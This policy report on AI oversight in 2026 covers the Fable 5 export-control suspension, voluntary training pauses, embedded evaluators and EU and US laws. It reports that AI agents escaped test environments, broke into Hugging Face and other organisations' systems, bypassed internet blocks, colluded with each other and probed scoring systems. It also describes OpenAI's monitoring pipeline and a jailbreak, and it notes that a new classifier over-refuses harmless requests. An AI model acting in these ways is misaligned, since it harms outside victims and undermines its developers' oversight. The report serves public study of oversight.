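Export controls still had official support in October, when Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said they could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Mayer Brown had suggested in June that the Commerce Department could publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models it covered. Such a control would be closer to a general rule than the private letter was.

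The administration instead pursued a voluntary accord with the largest companies. On 3 December officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to agree on deadlines. By the end of 2026 the companies are to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety, and by 31 January 2027 they are to adopt minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is about whether models do what their developers intend, and has no obvious connection to the Amazon jailbreak.

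### Secrecy and legal basis

The Commerce Department didn't publish the letter of 12 June, so outsiders pieced the case together from leaked copies, unnamed officials and Anthropic's posts. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a working jailbreak would help attackers. Officials could still have published the threshold they applied, or a summary of CAISI's results once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

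Secrecy also limited what other developers could learn. When the Garante published its nine conditions for ChatGPT, developers could compare their own products with the list. From the Fable 5 case, they could learn that a narrow jailbreak might be enough to get a model suspended, but not which kinds of jailbreak or how good a defence had to be. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier models. That sounds exaggerated, since the government let both models return while jailbreaks remained possible, but the letter included no standard that could be used to refute the claim.

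The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked it. The department also required a licence for every foreign person in the world, which was unusual because the risk it cited came from particular countries.

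Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal of the controls made it less urgent to decide whether the department had done so, but left the question unresolved. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* made the same point about the partial return on 26 June. A company that wants its product back has little reason to spend months testing the government's powers in court. X's settlement in Ireland also left a legal question open.

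Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by security researchers who helped draft the open letter, also accepts that states have a right to regulate AI companies but objects to how the government did it here.

### Who bore the cost

Export controls are also poorly suited to protecting people from a model whose abilities are available elsewhere. Reinsch warns that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other countries' products, as happened with satellites and encryption. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 could do everything Amazon's report had shown Fable 5 doing, so a Chinese intelligence officer would not have needed the American model for those tasks. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the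 United States would do better to regulate it at home.

The suspension probably harmed security teams more than most users. Ordinary customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks or longer, and Axios reported that the loss also weakened the cyber defences of US allies. The open letter criticised the government for taking the best models away from defenders.

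That complaint is hard to reconcile with their other argument, that these models aren't uniquely good at finding flaws. If other tools are nearly as good, defenders lost little, and if Mythos 5 is much better, officials had more reason to worry about who could use it. Anthropic more consistently holds that Mythos 5 is unusually powerful and that Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. If that is right, the most harmful part of the order was the ban on Mythos 5, which only selected partners had received and whose safeguards Amazon's report did not concern. The department exempted known American defenders two weeks later, and doing so on the first day would have avoided much of that harm.

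No study comparable to the ones on Italy's ChatGPT ban has measured what users lost. Some of the losses continued after the suspension ended, because the new classifier wrongly flags harmless coding and debugging requests as attacks more often than the old ones did. Within days of Fable 5's return, users were complaining that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

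## The developers' own pauses in 2026 and what regulators learned from them

In the months after Fable 5 returned, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily halted parts of their work. Officials had to learn about the halts largely from company posts and the press.

Most of the halts followed incidents in which AI agents got out of their test or training environments and reached other organisations' computers.

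| Halt | What stopped | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI, in force on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Yes, on 28 August |
| OpenAI, disclosed in late September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | No restart announced by early October |
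| OpenAI, reported on 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | The environments resumed after several weeks, but it is unclear when the evaluations did |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Not by 30 November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Not before January 2027 |

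### What OpenAI stopped

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards it for success. The model often has tools at this stage, such as a way to run code, so it can do damage long before its release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the two-week pause to the attack on Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model, might reach the company's Critical level for cyberattacks.

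The post describes the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause had probably ended by the time outsiders heard of it. If so, they could not have asked to inspect anything while it lasted.

OpenAI had already imposed a broader halt immediately after the attack. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could safely resume. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research had priority.

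OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the run on 28 August, but in mid-September The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* still described it as reportedly on hold. If a national newspaper couldn't tell whether the run had restarted, an official without special access probably couldn't either.

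In late September, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a block on internet access. AP connected it with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A regulator would need to know which account was right, because a flaw in one network filter needs a different fix from a behaviour that several models share.

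A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Supporters of a pause to gather information want regulators to have this kind of result, and OpenAI got it from its own tests before it halted the release.

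### What OpenAI learned about its own monitoring

OpenAI admitted in its August post that, before the attack, it had not monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning.

Small detectors in the new system first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or unauthorised access. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This resembles the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* on a very small scale, since one company stops one job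 because a test has gone wrong.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the figure varies widely between jobs. When companies object that a safety rule will be too expensive, as they often do, a regulator could use this published estimate as a starting point and ask other developers for theirs.

The company needed staff time to build all this, and the pause may well have provided it. But the attack had already exposed the gap in monitoring, so the company didn't need a pause to find it. In the post, the company promises a technical report and more work with outside organisations, but it doesn't promise to show a regulator anything.

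### What Anthropic stopped

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into outside systems because tests had been set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A month later, the company reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

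Halting the evaluations was sensible if the tests were causing break-ins, but it also stopped one of the main ways outsiders could learn what the models could do. The pause on polyoma experiments in the 1970s had the same drawback.

The later halts had different causes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay to pretraining. Anthropic wanted to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

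Anthropic has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases until it is better at detecting misuse. It is unclear when the release pause began. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either started after that or covers only newer models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says the release pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

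Amodei says the training delay let Anthropic move more people to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Few outsiders could do this work, so a training pause helps by freeing the engineers who understand the systems.

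A regulator can learn very little from the figure of 18,000 issues, though. It could include thousands of outdated software packages and only a few vulnerabilities that would let a thief copy the model weights. To write a security rule, officials would need to know how many of the issues were serious, how long they had existed and which kinds recurred.

### What was published, and what reached officials

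| Halt | What the company learned | What it published | What is known to have reached an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | It had gaps in isolation and monitoring | A description of the new safeguards and an incident report | The published documents |
| OpenAI, September | A new model did not reliably stay within its limits | An account of the incident behind the wider pause | The published account |
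| Anthropic, summer | It had set up some tests wrongly | A disclosure in July and a post in August | The published documents |
| Anthropic, autumn | It had more than 18,000 security issues | The total, and its reasons for the delay | A share prospectus |

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it files a registration document, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, points out that Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October said the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. The filing listed the delay among the risks to investors, five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure.

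The first public authority to receive a formal document about the delay may have been a securities regulator, which is not specifically concerned with model weights. The filing is still useful evidence, because a company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus. For that reason, even Tech Trenches, which is scathing about the delay, believes that Anthropic really moved something.

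### The Hugging Face reports

The first public warning came from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had paused its reinforcement learning. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) on 26 August, the same day METR published its investigation. METR described hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged messages and joined in the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked, and less to steal the answers.

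An agent trying to understand its scorer may attack anything connected to the scorer, so regulators would do better to require strong isolation of the whole test. Developers could have reduced the danger by storing the answers elsewhere if the agents had mainly been looking for answers.

The investigators reconstructed July's events from records that would have existed even if OpenAI had not paused anything in August. The pause may have given OpenAI's staff more time to answer questions, but the investigators still had only six days.

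METR could investigate because OpenAI gave it access. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models and free use of them. If a law gave it the power, a public authority investigating the same attack could demand what OpenAI declined to provide.

OpenAI drew one proposed rule from the episode. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, written for OpenAI two weeks after the reports, Lehane (2026) calls for a law requiring prompt written notice to the victim when a model in development gets past another organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. He also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, though OpenAI was still working out which ones should count.

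The notice rule would help organisations like Hugging Face, but the developer would still have to detect the break-in first. OpenAI took several days to connect its agents to an attack that their target had already made public.

### What authorities found out for themselves

The Federal Trade Commission began investigating AI companies without waiting for a pause. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. Axios added that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC usually keeps what companies give it confidential until it brings a case or closes the inquiry, so it may already know more about these halts than the public does.

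Like the privacy authorities in Italy and South Korea, the FTC could miss a danger outside its own area of law.

Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. A senator can question a company publicly and embarrass it if it refuses to answer, but normally needs a committee's subpoena power to force it to produce documents. The probe's main advantage is that Hawley can help write a law based on what he learns, which neither METR nor the FTC can do.

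Australia's government was in a weaker position. It learned of a breach involving Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, weeks after OpenAI did, and the breach was later the subject of a hearing. Even if OpenAI had halted all its training runs during those weeks, the government could not have asked useful questions, because it didn't know about the breach. A deadline for reporting incidents would have helped far more than a pause.

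All three were responding to incidents and could have acted without a pause. The voluntary halts also didn't give the authorities the kind of leverage the Garante had over ChatGPT.

### A safety case before training

In September OpenAI also proposed preparing safety cases before frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear plants and railways have used them for decades.

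At present, a company trains a model until something worries it, then stops. Under the proposal, it would have to write a safety case before every large run, explaining why the run was safe, and others would have time to read the argument and object. Officials would have no new model to examine, but the safety case would partly make up for this by describing the planned one.

The quality of a safety case depends on who can reject it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report served a similar purpose to a safety case, arguing how much danger came from AI that speeds up AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that part in May and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating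 it.

METR discovered this without a halt, but it had no power to make Anthropic stop or write a better report. thezvi worries that a less scrupulous company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the rules but means little. He complains that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually uses. A regulator that received safety cases would need staff who could recognise a weak survey, and CAISI, on a budget of $10 million a year, has few to spare.

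### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can learn about a company without stopping its work. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he promised them desks in the office, entry badges, company computers, and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They would talk directly to staff and publish without editorial control by Anthropic, which could remove sensitive information but not findings just because it disliked them.

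According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants them to assess training processes as well as finished models, report incidents and verify "at the level of nuts and bolts" that a company does what it claims. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would make the same commitment.

Anthropic's agreement with METR followed on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

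Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, apart from redactions the evaluator can challenge |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR has the third level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has the first level and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing an alarming finding, so SecureBio's silence would not be reassuring. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

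Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the current arrangement look better than it is. A bank supervisor works for the state, can demand any record and can order the bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR is a private charity that Anthropic chose and invited. The terms, as CNA describes them, cover what METR may tell the public but not what it must tell a government.

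### How fast is Anthropic moving?

The most important finding about frontier development in autumn 2026 came from access to a company that was still working. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its report on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work began well before the embedded evaluators arrived and is separate from theirs.

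METR saw data on every main stage of training, including how much computing power each stage used. It also saw scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for future ones, and it interviewed staff. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score, and compared how fast that score rose before and after October 2025.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. After weighing all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before,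 though they said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but was very unsure of that number. On the simplest reading, a company that has doubled its speed with AI would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before without it.

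Officials have often used computing power to decide which models to watch, as President Biden's 2023 order did. If Anthropic is speeding up mainly by using its own models for research, a limit on training computation would miss much of the cause. A rule would also have to address how companies use their models internally, as Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait does.

The models behind the acceleration were not public. Anthropic had finished training three of them in July, in August and September, and in September and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that without those models, someone could still argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. An earlier company estimate that left out the newest models put the acceleration at 1.7. That is well within METR's margin of error, so METR's access did more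 to rule out the one-jump explanation than to change the estimate.

The findings surprised well-informed people. thezvi says METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A halt would have made this question harder to answer. METR could have studied a stopped company's old records, but it would have had no results from the newest training runs and could not have tracked changes in staff opinion. In informal polls in October, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and were estimating their own speed, not the company's.

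METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become, because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check. It added that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison, but that further automation could speed up growth again.

METR found no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces part of the report in German. METR's visit lasted eleven weeks. If it had left after six days, as it did at OpenAI, it might have reported one of the conclusions it later abandoned.

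### Redactions and broken promises

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose this and publish a list of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. METR admitted that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

McCandlish defended the redactions, though he conceded that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. The details were commercially valuable, and he thought publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the details from the public, but not from a regulator that can protect secrets. Anthropic could give such a regulator the full report without helping a competitor.

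The redactions will also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research set in its own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, from reading the report and the policy, that it already has. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

Arrangements for embedded evaluators have drawn similar complaints. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR had called for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about the limits on access. These disputes are consistent with thezvi's complaint that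 evaluators are not getting all the access they were promised.

Some critics think there are too few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He says they have to read the company's many internal documents while designing their own tests, so some documents will go unread. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week. Krell also prefers it to no access, and wants the number of evaluators to rise as the models become more capable.

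METR's independence is harder to assess. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations pay for its work. It still depends on companies, because a developer that dislikes its findings can decline to invite it again. METR has nonetheless published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, first in May and then two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

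### Who can check a pause, and who ends it

The blog Tech Trenches argues against trusting voluntary pauses because nobody outside Anthropic could know that the training delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin. Anthropic wrote the plan, announced the delay and will decide when its security is good enough. The post also argues that the company had good commercial reasons to look responsible. It announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and they rose by about 7 per cent that morning. But the post acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the announcement, because index funds had to buy the shares the same day.

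Secrecy also encourages rumours. Nolan reports that in the days before the announcement, people in the industry claimed Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the claims, and some experts thought they were overblown. An authority with access could have checked whether they had any basis.

Six weeks may also be too short to matter if competitors continue. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his proposals, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A regulator that wanted to halt frontier development would have learned that autumn that a pause by one company is not enough.

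The companies accept part of the criticism. Amodei writes that letting big technology companies regulate themselves is not enough, and he proposes a law, with embedded evaluators to check that companies obey it. The evaluators could also judge difficult cases, such as whether research is about safety and so exempt from the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches replies that Anthropic has not said that anyone is checking compliance with the wait, or that it will publish a record of what the new model was used for.

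OpenAI's Lehane says the company will slow or stop work when the risk is unacceptable, as it has done before and as its safety framework requires. He acknowledges that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules, and he wants public standards and independent verification instead. OpenAI backed two California bills, one on approving independent assessors and one on registering AI auditors. On 30 November it went further and said it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than lose control of it. Tech Trenches notes that this promise came with no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

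Anthropic could answer much of the objection in January without waiting for a law. The six METR staff already have access to its internal systems and could compare the announced start of pretraining with records of what its computers were doing. Anthropic could also tell them in advance which security and alignment tests must succeed before training begins. It would still choose the tests itself, but METR would notice if it dropped a difficult one.

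## Waiting periods and powers to halt a model in law

During the voluntary pauses of 2026, officials depended largely on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish. A law can require a company to answer officials' questions, and it can bar the company from using or selling a model until it does. The European Union can now enforce rules of this kind against frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws, and members of Congress have proposed several ways to go further.

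### The EU's steps towards a halt

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and adds duties for models "with systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in several steps.

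| Article | What it allows | What officials gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists alerts the AI Office to a model that may be dangerous | A reason to investigate |
| 91 | The Commission demands documents and other information | The developer's own account |
| 92 | The Commission, or experts it appoints, evaluates the model | Test results of its own |
| 93 | The Commission tells the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A halt, or changes that make one unnecessary |
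| 101 | The Commission fines the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Leverage at every earlier step |

A request under Article 91 must state its purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. If the answers are inadequate, officials can examine the model. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* mentions access to source code and access through an API, an interface that lets outside software use a model.

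In this sequence, officials gather information before any halt, by questioning the developer and testing the model while it is on sale. The threat of a fine gives them some of the leverage that Italy's Garante got by blocking ChatGPT. A developer also does not have to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model in Europe.

On a plain reading, Article 93 may also let the Commission take a dangerous model off the market before evaluating it. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition, although every measure must be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission has never used the clause this way, and a developer would probably challenge such a move in court.

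If a developer in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make the offer binding and close the matter. The US Commerce Department had no comparable procedure in June 2026, when it lifted the controls on Fable 5 in exchange for loosely worded promises from Anthropic.

### What the Commission has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The news site Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

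The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

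The Commission sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies' incident reports did not add up to an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A halt would not have solved this problem, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, whether or not its work is paused.

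The requests have produced answers slowly, and in early November officials were still analysing replies to questions they had sent in August. The Garante also got its detailed answers from OpenAI only after the halt. Requests alone probably take longer than a halt to change a product, because the developer loses no customers while officials read the replies.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some experts think the Act applies only to models on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could have questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack only after it happened. Officials who want to prevent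 such attacks would need to examine the tests beforehand.

Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. This is sensible whatever one thinks of halting models, because the Commission could not justify withdrawing a model or leaving it alone if it couldn't check the developer's figures.

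### Reporting laws in three US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in 2026.

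A California official who reads an alarming summary can ask questions, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the company has broken the law. But SB 53 gives neither the power to keep the model off the market while they investigate.

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why Anthropic supported all three laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but didn't know what form they would take, so rules written then might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Reports and published test results would give legislators evidence for more precise rules later. The argument for a pause to gather information uses the same reasoning, but this approach would gather the evidence without a pause.

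By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived, but he did not credit any of it to developers' filings with a state. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed governments that spring. Anthropic learned what Mythos could do by building and testing it. A training pause would not have taught state officials anything comparable, though a delay before release gave defenders time to prepare.

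### Merger review as a model

Since the 1970s, US merger law has combined a fixed waiting period with a power to demand documents. Companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then normally wait 30 days before completing it. If officials see no problem, they can end the wait early or let it run out. If they need to know more, they send a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies usually can't complete the merger until 30 days after they have substantially complied. Officials have to convince a court to block the merger permanently.

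A company that answers slowly prolongs its own wait. If the Garante had used this rule, OpenAI would have had to hand over its risk assessment before ChatGPT returned, not three weeks afterwards. Officials also face a deadline, because the companies can go ahead when the second 30 days run out unless the government has gone to court or the two sides have agreed on more time. The biologists whose work NIH suspended in 2025 had no similar right to resume if the policy was late.

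Documents are less informative about an AI model than about a merger. A company's sales records can show that it competes closely with the firm it wants to buy, but a developer may have no document that shows what its model can do. An AI version of merger review would need to count access for testers as part of the developer's response, so that the final waiting period began only once testers had a working model and enough computing power. It would also need a court or another independent body that could decide quickly, because a year of litigation is longer than most models stay at the frontier.

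### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to requiring a period of study by law. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in the Senate in September 2025. The Department of Energy would set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and nobody could release such a model without taking part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and those who broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day.

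The department would test the models, use outside assessors where feasible, and look for signs that a system might escape human control. Within 360 days it would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, based partly on the results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill does not set a fixed waiting period or require a model to pass testing. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done badly, unless another law stopped it. This makes the bill almost purely a way of gathering information, with the ban on release as the penalty for refusing to provide it. Officials would also see each model before the public did, and the 360-day deadline would push them to turn what they learned into a proposal for a permanent law, which Congress would still have to pass. Congress has not yet passed the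 current bill, which will lapse in January 2027 if it isn't enacted before the new Congress begins.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The pause would last as long as officials took to write those rules, so a company opposed to regulation would gain nothing by delaying them. But legislators who wanted AI stopped for good could extend the pause indefinitely by never finishing the rules.

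Other bills would give officials a "kill switch", a power to have a dangerous model shut down. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that legislators have not specified who would use it, what it would shut off, or when. The Fable 5 suspension had similar defects. A kill switch is useful in an emergency, but officials would learn from it only if the law also required the company to hand over specified information while its model was off.

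*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a permanent AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, so that officials would not have to stretch export controls again. The agency would apply one process to every developer, and allied countries could recognise each other's reviews. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for a statute, because a later administration can undo executive measures as easily as this one made them.

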